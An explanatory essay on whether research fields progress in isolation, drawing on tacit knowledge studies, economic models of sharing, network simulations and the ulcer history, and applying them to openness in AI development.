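# Can a Research Field Make Progress in Isolation? Open Publication, the Spread of Ideas, and Medicine as an Analogy for AI

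## What does it mean for a research field to work in isolation?

Research isolation occurs when a laboratory, a country or a group of countries does research without exchanging findings with others working on the same problems. War, censorship, commercial secrecy or a decision to withhold a dangerous result can cause it. Sociologists and historians of science have studied research isolation for decades. It is now a practical question in artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies do much of the most advanced work and publish only part of it.

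Two claims about AI depend on whether a research field can make progress in isolation. One is that AI progress requires open exchange across institutions and countries, so a developer who stopped exchanging would slow down or stall. The other is that AI would be safer if a small number of closed projects did the advanced research and kept the results to themselves. These claims tend to come from opposite camps, but both can be true. If exchange speeds research up, restricting it slows research down, and people who fear that AI is outrunning human control will welcome the delay. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness probably both speeds AI up somewhat and makes the race between developers closer. Evidence about how openness affects the speed of research therefore does not settle whether openness makes AI safer.

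### Closed and cut off

"Isolation" can mean two things. A lab or a country is *closed* when it does not release its own findings, though it may still read other people's. Researchers are *cut off* when they cannot receive other people's findings, whether or not they publish their own.

A lab can easily keep its own findings secret while still learning from research published elsewhere. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026), they said they had told the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. In the same statement, they cited an article that a university cryptographer had published the day before.

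Conversely, researchers can publish openly and still be cut off from a result elsewhere. British physics laboratories at the end of the 1960s published in journals like anyone else, but they were cut off from the design of a new high-pressure gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory got the laser working early in 1968, and the design stayed secret for two years. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the device then reached Britain.

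If cut-off researchers do badly, a closed lab still may not, because it can read everyone else's papers. But it has that advantage only while others keep publishing, so if every lab closes, every lab is also cut off.

Isolation also varies in scale. A single lab can be isolated inside an open country without anyone having ordered it. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers in 1971. One was a defence laboratory that talked to all the others. Among the remaining six, eight of the fifteen possible pairs did not know of each other's work on the device, and they made no new contacts when he told them. In wartime, isolation tends to follow national borders, and during the Cold War it separated blocs. The many labs within a bloc can still talk to each other, so a researcher in an isolated bloc is much less cut off than one in an isolated lab, and findings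 about one situation don't automatically apply to the other.

Some people doubt that such barriers work at all. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". The two companies cited this article. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, gave no evidence for this claim in the article, but two labs did find weaknesses separately, which is weak evidence for it.

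### How findings travel

Papers are the most obvious way for ideas to spread between research groups. In 2017 Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly posting their latest work on preprint servers (public archives for papers not yet peer reviewed), presenting it at conferences, and sometimes releasing the source code. Researchers still meet at conferences. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main ones in machine learning, runs this December in Sydney, with official satellites in Atlanta and Paris. Researchers also bring ideas with them when they change employers or do internships.

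AI has some channels that older sciences lacked or used less. Developers can share a model's training data. They can also release its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download and run the "open-weights" model, often without seeing the code or data behind it.

The last channel is the product itself, since customers and rivals can see what it does even if the company publishes nothing. Just knowing that something is possible can help a great deal. One physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody who hadn't heard of one working would believe it could, but "once you know it will go you can do it." By that standard, Anthropic and OpenAI gave away useful information in December merely by announcing that there were weaknesses to find.

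### Why reading the paper is often not enough

British laser builders had papers to read once the Canadians went public in 1970. But nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or taken on someone from it. The device was neither huge nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simplest version could put together another in a few days.

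The missing detail was often very small. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave the example of a wire. Somebody working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. Its inductance was then too high, and the laser would not lase. Somebody who had seen a working model would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. The information laboratories did receive could also mislead them. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it could not manage. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

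This kind of know-how is usually called *tacit knowledge*, a term that goes back to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defined it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. This deliberately broad definition includes tricks that people hide or that a journal has no room for. It also covers cases where the expert and the novice attend to different variables, so the novice never asks the right question, and things that one person has to point at or let another feel. Other examples are habits that nobody has noticed are important, which a visitor picks up without realizing it. The most extreme cases are skills like speaking one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

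Collins's second case concerned physicists in two blocs, Russia and the West. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had been reporting that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being struck. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, and the Moscow team reported values up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them but got no higher than about 50 million. Much of the skill was in hanging the crystal from a loop of thread so that hardly any vibration leaked away. In the summer of 1998 Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Moscow physicist returned a year later with another crystal, and in June 1999, after another week's work, the group measured a Q above 100 million, the first such result in the West.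 A Glasgow physicist then repeated the result at Stanford without a Russian colleague present.

Collins attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and the case does not support a much stronger claim. Western physicists could not rule out that the Moscow group had special crystals from a military programme, and after the Cold War they had few ways of judging which Russian groups to believe. The visits also helped them judge this. After a few days in Moscow the Glasgow team was convinced, although it had never seen a high reading, and it stayed convinced through months of failure.

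An AI program is easier to copy than a laser, but Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that other researchers can struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper. The results depend heavily on the computers used and on how the developers tuned the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Sharing the code removes much of that difficulty, though it presumably does not pass on the judgement that went into choosing the settings. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, watched psychologists repeat one another's studies and found that they also relied on tacit knowledge.

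What readers already know matters as much as how open the writer is. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and cited earlier research in which firms that did their own research and development made better use of other people's. They also drew on the psychology of learning, including a study in which students who already knew one programming language learned a second far more effectively. The laser builders fit this pattern, since laboratories with more expertise tended to need fewer visits.

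A firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later, however much others publish. A group can also isolate itself. Cohen and Levinthal warned that colleagues who share a very specialised language may stop taking in outside work at all, which is known as the "not invented here" syndrome. A closed lab that does a lot of research and reads widely is better placed to use outside work than an open lab that has let its skills lapse.

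### The norm of sharing, and degrees of openness

Scientists have long held that they ought to share their findings. The classic statement of this view is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the sociologist Robert Merton listed "communism", meaning common ownership, among the norms of science. He argued that findings come out of collaboration and belong to the community. Discoverers keep only recognition and esteem, which they have to publish to get, so they have a selfish reason to publish as well as a duty. Secrecy violates the norm, and Merton gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who did not communicate important discoveries and whom later generations admired with some disapproval. Merton noted that medicine, though commercial, also treated knowledge as common property, and that the profession had usually frowned on doctors who took out patents.

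This describes what scientists think they should do, but their practice is less consistent. Scientists at nearly every laser laboratory first told Collins that anyone could come and look around. When pressed, some admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One claimed to tell "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Hillmert judged in *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science* that social scientists increasingly recognise Merton's principles but have not fully put them into practice.

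It is therefore misleading to sort labs into open and closed. Bostrom described openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about source code, data, safety techniques or goals, and can share more of one than another. Even the most open lab could share more, he observed, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices. Krakovna suggested that developers deliberately choose what to share, for example by publishing the part of a program that specifies an AI system's goals and withholding the part that makes it good at achieving them.

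The same company can also make different choices within a few months. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how an AI model had helped researchers find better attacks on two cryptographic schemes, neither of which affected any system in use. The weaknesses that the company kept back in December were in cryptography that people rely on today. For findings like these, the useful standard is *open publication*, which means releasing methods and results soon enough, and in enough detail, for outsiders to check them and build on them.

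### Discovery, confirmation and use

Whether a field can progress in isolation depends on whether progress means that somebody makes a discovery, that others confirm it, or that people put it to use. The sapphire measurements show that these can happen many years apart. Researchers in Moscow had their result about twenty years before anyone in the West confirmed it, and the main intended use of sapphire, as mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors, still had to wait for larger crystals.

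In the short run, discovery seems to need outsiders less than other parts of research do. The Canadians built their laser in secret. Collins noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were still no more than six months behind on the more advanced version, although the simpler design had apparently never occurred to either laboratory.

Results are harder to confirm alone, and Merton made confirmation part of science's goal, which he defined as extending "certified knowledge". How much a closed lab loses by working alone depends on what checking involves. HAWK, one of the two schemes in Anthropic's July work, is an easy case. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The other result was a subtler speed-up against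 a reduced form of AES, a very widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof can help with such a claim, but experts may still have to judge whether the theorem as written is the one that matters. Outsiders cannot check the methods behind the December findings because they do not have them.

The use of a discovery can lag far behind the discovery itself. Researchers in China discovered the malaria drug artemisinin in the 1970s, but it took decades to reach most of the patients who needed it. The use of a technology can also spread without an understanding of how it works. Three of the seven British laboratories wanted a TEA laser mainly as a tool for other experiments, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own.

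## Why would exchange between researchers speed up a field?

The economic case for exchange starts from a difference between ideas and most other goods. Two firms can use the same design for a machine at the same time, but not the same machine. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, called a good *rival* if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and *non-rival* if it doesn't. A design is non-rival because copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it, whereas a skill is rival because the person who has it can only be in one place, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

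An owner can sometimes stop other people from using a non-rival good. Romer gave the example of computer code, which an owner can protect through the law or with encryption. A closed lab similarly keeps others from using its findings, which leaves everyone else with less knowledge without adding to the lab's own.

When researchers don't share a result, much of the loss to outsiders is time. Heesen (2017) pointed out in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that other researchers can use an unshared result only after producing it again themselves. Repeating a published result is less wasteful, because everyone then knows the result is more secure.

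Outsiders also have less information when they choose their next experiment. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described information as the main input to invention apart from the inventor's talent. When a line of research is new, nobody can tell which approaches are promising, so Arrow suggested starting with many and dropping the weaker ones as results come in. Each of those decisions should draw on every project's results, so projects have to share their findings freely. In some simulations, however, a community that shares everything gives up on good ideas too early.

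Findings can also be more valuable when combined. Baumol (1991) argued in *Growth, the Market and Dissemination of Technology* that rival firms' inventions often complement each other. If one computer maker develops a longer-lasting battery and another makes its laptop a quarter lighter, customers would rather have a laptop with both improvements.

### Four labs and twelve advances

Suppose a field needs twelve advances, and each of four labs makes three a year. If the labs share all their results and never duplicate each other's work, they have all twelve after one year. A lab working alone would take four years.

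Now suppose that one lab stops publishing but keeps reading what the other three publish. After a year it has all twelve advances, three of its own and nine from the others, while the other labs have only nine. If they divide the work of rediscovering the missing three, it takes them another four months, which adds up to a year of one lab's work spent repeating what the first lab has already done.

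The closed lab has gained a lead of three advances, but it would have held twelve if it had published too. The same is true however many of its rivals have already closed:

| Number of closed labs | Each open lab holds after a year | Each closed lab holds after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | – | 3 |

When a lab stops publishing, its own total of advances stays the same and every other lab's total falls by three. A lab that cares about being ahead therefore has a reason to stop no matter what the others do. If all four stop for this reason, each ends the year with three advances instead of twelve, and none is ahead.

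The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2023) writes in Nautilus that companies can learn from academic findings, but academics often can't learn from companies.

In practice labs do duplicate each other's work. If each lab's three finds are a random draw from the twelve, any one lab misses a given advance with probability 3/4, and all four miss it with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent. If the labs compare notes only at the end of the year, they hold 8.2 different advances on average rather than twelve. A lab that keeps its own results secret but sees the others' still holds 8.2, while the others hold 6.9. Its lead is about 1.3 advances, compared with 3 when no work is duplicated, because the other labs have usually found more than half of its discoveries themselves.

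Duplication also makes the timing of exchange important. Labs that share results as they get them, or say in advance what they are working on, can avoid working on the same problems and get back towards twelve, which they can't do by pooling annually.

In the example so far, labs can make the advances in any order. Often one step has to come before the next, so every lab is working on the same problem. *Information sharing and cumulative innovation in business networks* (Saint-Paul, 2003) models this case. Each firm finds the next step at random times, at an average rate of λ steps a year, and N firms that share every step advance at a rate of λN. Four labs that would each average three steps a year alone therefore again average twelve a year by sharing. The gain comes entirely from chance differences in when the labs finish. The first lab to finish publishes, and the other three drop their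 unfinished attempts and start on the next step. If every lab needed exactly four months for each step, they would all finish together and sharing would gain them nothing.

Combining findings could raise the benefit above a factor of four. A lab with three advances can try three pairs of them, so four isolated labs can try at most twelve pairs in total. A lab with all twelve advances can try 66. Isolation may therefore delay some progress rather than prevent it. A short forum post, *A small observation about the AI arms race*, suggests that if leading AI labs kept their insights secret for years and then decided to cooperate, the combined insights might allow a sudden jump in capability.

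### When sharing doesn't change who wins

Under what sociologists call the *priority rule*, the first researcher to publish a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argued that the rule gives scientists a reason to publish quickly once they have made a discovery, but also to hide anything useful until then. Heesen described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which all players do better if everyone cooperates, but each does better still by not cooperating.

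Strevens proposed that even self-interested scientists would all agree to sign a contract to share information. In his model, each research programme has some chance of making the discovery at each future date. He assumed that these chances are independent and that exchanging information improves them. For races in which both programmes would eventually make the discovery, he worked out the conditions under which sharing doesn't change each programme's probability of making it first.

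Sharing leaves two competing programmes in the same order if it raises each one's overall chance of success without changing its timing, brings both forward by the same amount of time, or shortens both timetables by the same factor. For example, suppose one lab would take ten months and another twelve. If sharing halves both times, the first lab still wins by a month. If sharing takes four months off each, the first lab still wins by two. In both cases, the discovery arrives sooner and each lab is more likely to succeed.

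The result fails if sharing helps one lab more than the other. If sharing saves the slower lab four months and the faster lab one, the slower lab wins by finishing in eight months while the other takes nine. This is a serious limitation, since a lab that is well ahead will usually give more help than it gets. It might still agree to share if it didn't know it was ahead, but the people running a strong lab probably think they are ahead. Strevens's result is most useful for competitors of roughly equal strength, or for findings that would help them all about equally.

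Strevens also didn't show that sharing everything is the best arrangement. A contract that required stronger programmes to share more than weaker ones might do better. He thought such contracts would be too costly to run, and that among the practical options, sharing everything is better than sharing nothing.

### The argument from incentives

So far we have assumed that each lab does the same amount of research whether or not it shares. Arrow doubted that this would hold for private firms. He wrote that making information free gets the best use out of it but gives nobody a reason to pay for producing it. In Romer's example, a firm might spend 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then build a factory and hire workers. If competition forced the price down to the cost of making one more drive, the firm's revenue would cover the factory and the wages but not the engineers'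 design work.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter concluded that some monopoly power is useful. In his account, as Baumol summarised it, an innovator that beats its competitors earns unusually high profits until they catch up, and the prospect of those profits funds further innovation. On this view, forcing every firm to publish could slow a field by reducing the research done in it.

Arrow accepted part of this argument. He thought that firms would invest too little in research, and least of all in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. But he saw that restricting access to findings makes everyone's research less efficient and so reduces how much gets done. He proposed that governments and other non-profit bodies pay for research.

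Arrow also argued that an established monopoly has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. If a firm already earns 80 from its monopoly and an invention would raise that to 100, the firm gains only 20, whereas an inventor selling to a competitive industry could collect the full 100. Arrow assumed that the inventor could charge for the invention, so his argument is against protecting incumbents, not for giving ideas away.

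The four-lab example gives a rough idea of how far investment would have to fall to cancel the benefit of openness. If the labs never duplicated each other's work, a rule of openness would leave them worse off than complete isolation only if it cut each lab's output by more than three-quarters, from three advances a year to fewer than 0.75. But secrecy is rarely complete, because findings leak through products and departing employees. Baumol cited estimates by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues that information about an innovation spreads, on average, about a year after its introduction. If findings leak that quickly anyway, the rule only makes them available somewhat sooner, and a much smaller fall in investment could cancel the benefit.

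Some exclusivity may therefore be better than either extreme. In a model by Acs and Sanders (2008), stronger intellectual property rights first increase innovation and then, past some point, reduce it. There is also some evidence that firms can lose market power without lasting harm to innovation. In *Competition, Innovation and the Use of Innovations*, Symeonidis studied British industries after Britain introduced laws against cartels in the late 1950s. Compared with industries that had been competitive all along, the former cartels produced fewer innovations in the short run, but there was no significant long-run effect, and their use of innovations rose throughout. The reform increased competition but did not force anyone to publish, so the study tests only part of the incentive argument.

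### A general rule and a single open lab

Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI. He first considered a general push towards openness, through regulation, intellectual property law or a change in cultural norms. Such a push would reduce duplicated effort and spare developers from negotiating over patents, but it might also reduce spending on research. He concluded that the overall effect on the speed of progress was ambiguous.

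Bostrom was more confident about the case where a single developer is more open than its commercial interest requires. The other developers can still profit from their own secrets, so most of the incentive problem disappears, and he judged it plausible that the extra openness would speed up AI, especially for theoretical work and improved methods. He assumed that the developer would otherwise have spent the lost profits on something that doesn't affect technology. This matters because a lab that puts its profits back into research would have less to spend on it.

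Giving inventions away can reduce innovation, even if only one actor does it. *Growth Effects of non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) models an economy in which philanthropists invent new goods that anyone may produce, alongside firms that invent for profit. The free goods raise growth at first, but they also take business from the firms, which then invent less. Under some conditions, total innovation ends up lower in the long run. Bostrom took this model into account and therefore limited his favourable verdict mainly to research that doesn't produce a direct competitor to a commercial product.

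American data give some reason to doubt that public support generally crowds out private research. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, found that patents with government funding but private owners made up only about 2 per cent of all patents but accounted for roughly 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth. These patents were also associated with more research by businesses. But their owners could charge for the inventions, unlike the free goods in Saint-Paul's model. Economists cannot yet weigh these effects against each other. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review, found little agreement on how large the social benefits of research are or how to measure the benefits that spill over to others.

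### Why rivals publish anyway

Heesen argues that scientists publish, even when secrecy could give them an advantage over competitors, because they can get credit for part of a discovery. In his model, several scientists compete to finish a project with several stages. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and claim the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next one. Heesen proved that publishing every stage is the only equilibrium if the credit for each stage is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier stages get more than their proportional share.

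Publishing an intermediate result can earn a scientist more credit than keeping it secret. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a problem with two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit to whoever publishes it first. If one of them finishes the first stage and publishes it, she earns one unit and has an even chance of earning the second, for an average of 1.5. If she keeps it secret, half the time she finishes the second stage before her rival finishes the first, and earns both units. The other half of the time, her rival publishes the first stage and she has an even chance of earning the unit for the second, so her average is 1.25.

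But if the second stage is worth more than two units of credit, scientists do better by keeping quiet. Heesen's explanation is therefore less persuasive for a company that earns little until it has a working product. Scientists can also regret publishing. Heesen noted that Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes seem to have lost the race to build the first working laser partly because their paper on the theory encouraged other teams.

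Companies have other reasons to publish. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, because this builds their reputations. The most talented young researchers gain the most from this, so a company that wants to hire them has to let them publish. The company can still patent the work. It may also own something that becomes more valuable when others use its ideas. For instance, a software firm can give its program away and sell technical support for it. Because copying takes time and effort, the firm that had the idea often keeps a head start even after publishing it.

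Firms also trade findings. Baumol described research by Eric von Hippel on small American steel mills. Most of the mills answered direct competitors' technical questions, and even trained those competitors' staff for free, on the understanding that they would return the favour. In some industries, firms sign contracts to use each other's patents. The firm with the less valuable collection pays the difference, so it would pay more if it hid an invention.

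Groups like these can shut out a firm that takes ideas without sharing its own. Baumol, quoted in Saint-Paul's paper on business networks, estimated that in an industry of ten similar firms, nine that share can each expect nine times as many innovations as the one left out. The three open labs could likewise cut off the closed one. It would then hold three advances after a year instead of twelve, while each of them would still hold nine.

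Firms may share even without that threat. In Saint-Paul's model, publishing an invention costs a firm some profit now, because its rivals catch up. But it also sets every firm to work on the next step, which the inventor will be able to use too. When the other firms are sharing, a firm has a reason to join them only if

(profit from being one step ahead) ÷ (profit when everyone has taken the step) ≤ (r − λ(A − 1)) ÷ (r − λN(A − 1)).

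Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, and A is the factor by which everyone's profits grow when the whole industry moves up a step. Suppose r is 5 per cent a year, each firm makes one invention a year, and each step adds 1 per cent to profits. With two firms, the right-hand side is 1.33, so a firm that could earn 1.5 times as much by keeping its invention secret would keep it secret. With four firms, the right-hand side is 4, and the same firm might publish.

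A larger network does not always help. Saint-Paul also modeled a market in which firms sell differentiated products. In that market, sharing was harder to sustain when there were more firms, because a lead over many rivals was worth more than a lead over a few.

In his model, it is also always stable for nobody to share, since a firm that expects nothing back has no reason to share. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* presents a model of scientific networks that also has two stable states, a large, open network and a small one that is less open and less creative. A seemingly minor change in policy can shrink the large network to the small one.

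## Can a research community learn more by sharing less?

The four labs in the earlier example could only gain from reading each other's results, because every advance they shared was real. In practice, experimental results can be misleading. A good drug can do badly in a small trial, and if every researcher hears about that trial, they may all give up on the drug. Zollman (2007) simulated groups of scientists facing this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Groups whose members saw fewer of their colleagues' results were more likely to reach the right answer, but they took longer.

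### How the simulation works

Zollman, a philosopher, adapted a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows how often the old one works. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and the scientists don't know which. (In the simulation it is better.) Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one. The same four steps then repeat:

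1. Each scientist gives her patients whichever treatment she thinks is better.
2. She records how many of them recover.
3. She looks at the results of her neighbours, the scientists she is linked to in a network.
4. She revises her confidence using all the results she has seen.

The simulation stops when every scientist is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better, or when nobody is using it any more. In the second case the scientists never return to the new treatment, because giving more patients the old one produces no evidence about the new one.

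The scientists revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients, and the new one for either 55 or 45 per cent. A scientist whose confidence is p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), and after a trial of the new treatment

new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures).

Each success multiplies her odds by about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

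If the new treatment's true success rate is 55 per cent, a trial with ten patients will produce four or fewer successes about 26 per cent of the time. Four successes and six failures reduce by a third the odds that the new treatment is better, so a scientist who was 55 per cent confident in it drops to 45 per cent and goes back to the old treatment.

One scientist's bad luck does more damage if everyone hears about it. In a hypothetical ring of four scientists, each is linked only to the two beside her. In order around the ring, A is 55 per cent confident in the new treatment, B 40 per cent, C 58 per cent and D 45 per cent. Only A and C, who sit opposite each other, test it. Four of A's ten patients recover. Five of C's ten recover, a result that leaves the odds unchanged.

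If all four scientists see every result, A's trial lowers C's confidence from 58 to 48 per cent. Nobody's confidence is now above 50 per cent, so nobody tests the new treatment again. But if they share only with their neighbours in the ring, C never sees A's result and runs another trial. Suppose seven of her next ten patients recover. D also saw A's bad trial, but C's result raises her confidence to 55 per cent, so she starts testing too. A can see D's results, so she may eventually resume testing as well.

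With these starting beliefs, the group abandons the better treatment after one round about 25 per cent of the time if everyone shares everything, and about 7 per cent of the time if they share only around the ring. Under full sharing, the group abandons it if nine or fewer of the 20 patients recover, whereas in the ring A and C must each get unlucky results.

### Speed against reliability

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of several networks. In one, the scientists formed a ring. In another, one member of the ring was also linked to everyone else, and in a third, all the scientists were linked to each other. Scientists in the ring found the better treatment most often, and those in the fully connected network found it least often. In the runs where scientists found it, the fully connected network was the fastest and the ring was the slowest.

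He then tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the groups of six, the proportion of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and groups with fewer links were more successful. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were each missing at most three of the possible links. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference to accuracy, so having one very well-connected scientist did no special harm.

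Sparse networks do better because disappointing results reach fewer scientists. After such results, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most accurate group of six. The most accurate group, which was sparsely connected, therefore tested both treatments for longer. Philosophers call this *transient diversity*, a period in which a community keeps testing several approaches before it settles on one. The period has to end, because a community that never settles keeps giving some patients the worse treatment. Good results also spread slowly through a sparse network, which is why the accurate groups took so long.

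The benefit of sharing less also depends on whether the new treatment is better than the old one. If it is, sharing less helps protect the community from dropping it. If the new treatment is worse, every network eventually rejects it, and well-connected networks do so sooner.

### When is evidence poor enough for this to matter?

Zollman made his two treatments very hard to tell apart, with one working 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent. Each scientist treated 1,000 patients a round, but even on the better treatment, fewer than half the patients will recover in about 46 per cent of trials that size. If the better treatment worked 52.5 per cent of the time, this would happen in only about 5 per cent of trials.

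Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulation with a much wider range of settings. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5 per cent. It also shrank as groups and trials got larger. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time and the fully connected network found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected network took 20, a delay few people would accept for an extra 0.88 percentage points of reliability.

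Sharing less therefore helps only when there are few researchers, their trials are small and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues found it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred having some scientists keep testing an option that looks worse, or requiring more data before anyone drops it. They cited simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the option they think is inferior. When scientists did this often enough, fully connected groups did better than rings. This makes sense, because a run of bad luck can't end the research if somebody always keeps testing.

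In a 2016 draft of the paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version says only that their results should lower confidence "to some degree" that the effect is common in real science. The milder wording seems right, because nobody knows which settings of the model match which real fields, so the simulations can't show that the effect is rare. Still, given these results, anyone who wants researchers to share less should first explain why stubbornness or higher standards of evidence wouldn't achieve the same benefit with fewer drawbacks.

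### Did a widely read study delay the cure for ulcers?

Zollman later illustrated his argument with the history of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer published a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that the bacteria seen in earlier studies had come from contamination.

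After that, most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for more than two decades. But in 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a stomach biopsy. He and Barry Marshall later argued that the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused ulcers, but many colleagues still trusted Palmer's conclusion. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and treated himself with antibiotics. The medical consensus changed in the 1990s, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

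Zollman suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard about Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too set in their views to believe it. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, doubted this explanation. They changed the simulation to make it more like real research. In their version, scientists who pursue the better theory have more and more success with it, and they can learn from criticism. The ring lost its advantage if scientists waited until a rival theory had looked better for ten rounds before switching to it, or if they treated theories with similar success rates as equally good.

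They then looked for simulated histories that resembled the ulcer case, with scientists working on both theories at the start and a mistaken consensus that lasted no more than a third of the period. About 7 per cent of the histories from rings fitted this description, compared with 0.6 per cent of those from fully connected groups. Frey and Šešelja concluded that wide sharing was probably not the cause, and that a lack of criticism or caution was more likely.

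The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Fully connected groups rarely fitted the case because they tended to agree on one theory too quickly, whereas ulcer researchers pursued both theories for decades. That suggests ulcer researchers were not a fully connected group, but Palmer's paper could still have done harm by reaching so many of them. Frey and Šešelja described their work as a first step towards fitting the model to the case.

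A more basic problem with the ulcer example is that Palmer's mistake came from his method, not from bad luck. He used a Gram stain, which shows *H. pylori* poorly, while Warren used a silver stain, which shows it well. In Zollman's model, more trials tend to even out bad luck, but another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have repeated Palmer's mistake. If his paper had received less publicity, more people might have kept looking for bacteria, and one of them might have tried a different stain. But a critic who asked about the stain could have achieved the same thing faster.

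The two treatments were also much less similar than the ones in Zollman's simulations. Frey and Šešelja cite success rates of around 90 per cent for antibiotics and below 30 per cent for antacids. A modest trial would have revealed a gap that large, if anyone influential had run one. And the acid theory was not entirely wrong, since doctors still use acid-reducing treatment for ulcers that the bacterium doesn't cause. Frey and Šešelja also warn that philosophers can pick historical examples that suit their theories.

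### A contest with three rules about sharing

Simulated scientists never get discouraged or copy a rival to save effort. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested the effects of sharing on real people, using a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. 733 people signed up. The task, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that would annotate 100,000 genetic sequences as quickly and accurately as possible. Contestants could submit code as often as they liked, and an automated test scored each submission.

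Boudreau and Lakhani sorted the contestants by skill and randomly divided them into three groups of about 244, each with its own rule:

- In the secret group, nobody could see anyone else's code during the contest.
- In the open group, everyone could read each piece of code as soon as its author submitted it.
- In the mixed group, code stayed secret for the first week. Everyone could then read all of it, along with anything submitted in the second week.

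Each group had the same total prize money. In the secret group, all of it went to the people who wrote the best programs. In the open group, these winners got half, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Secret | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Total submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
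| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

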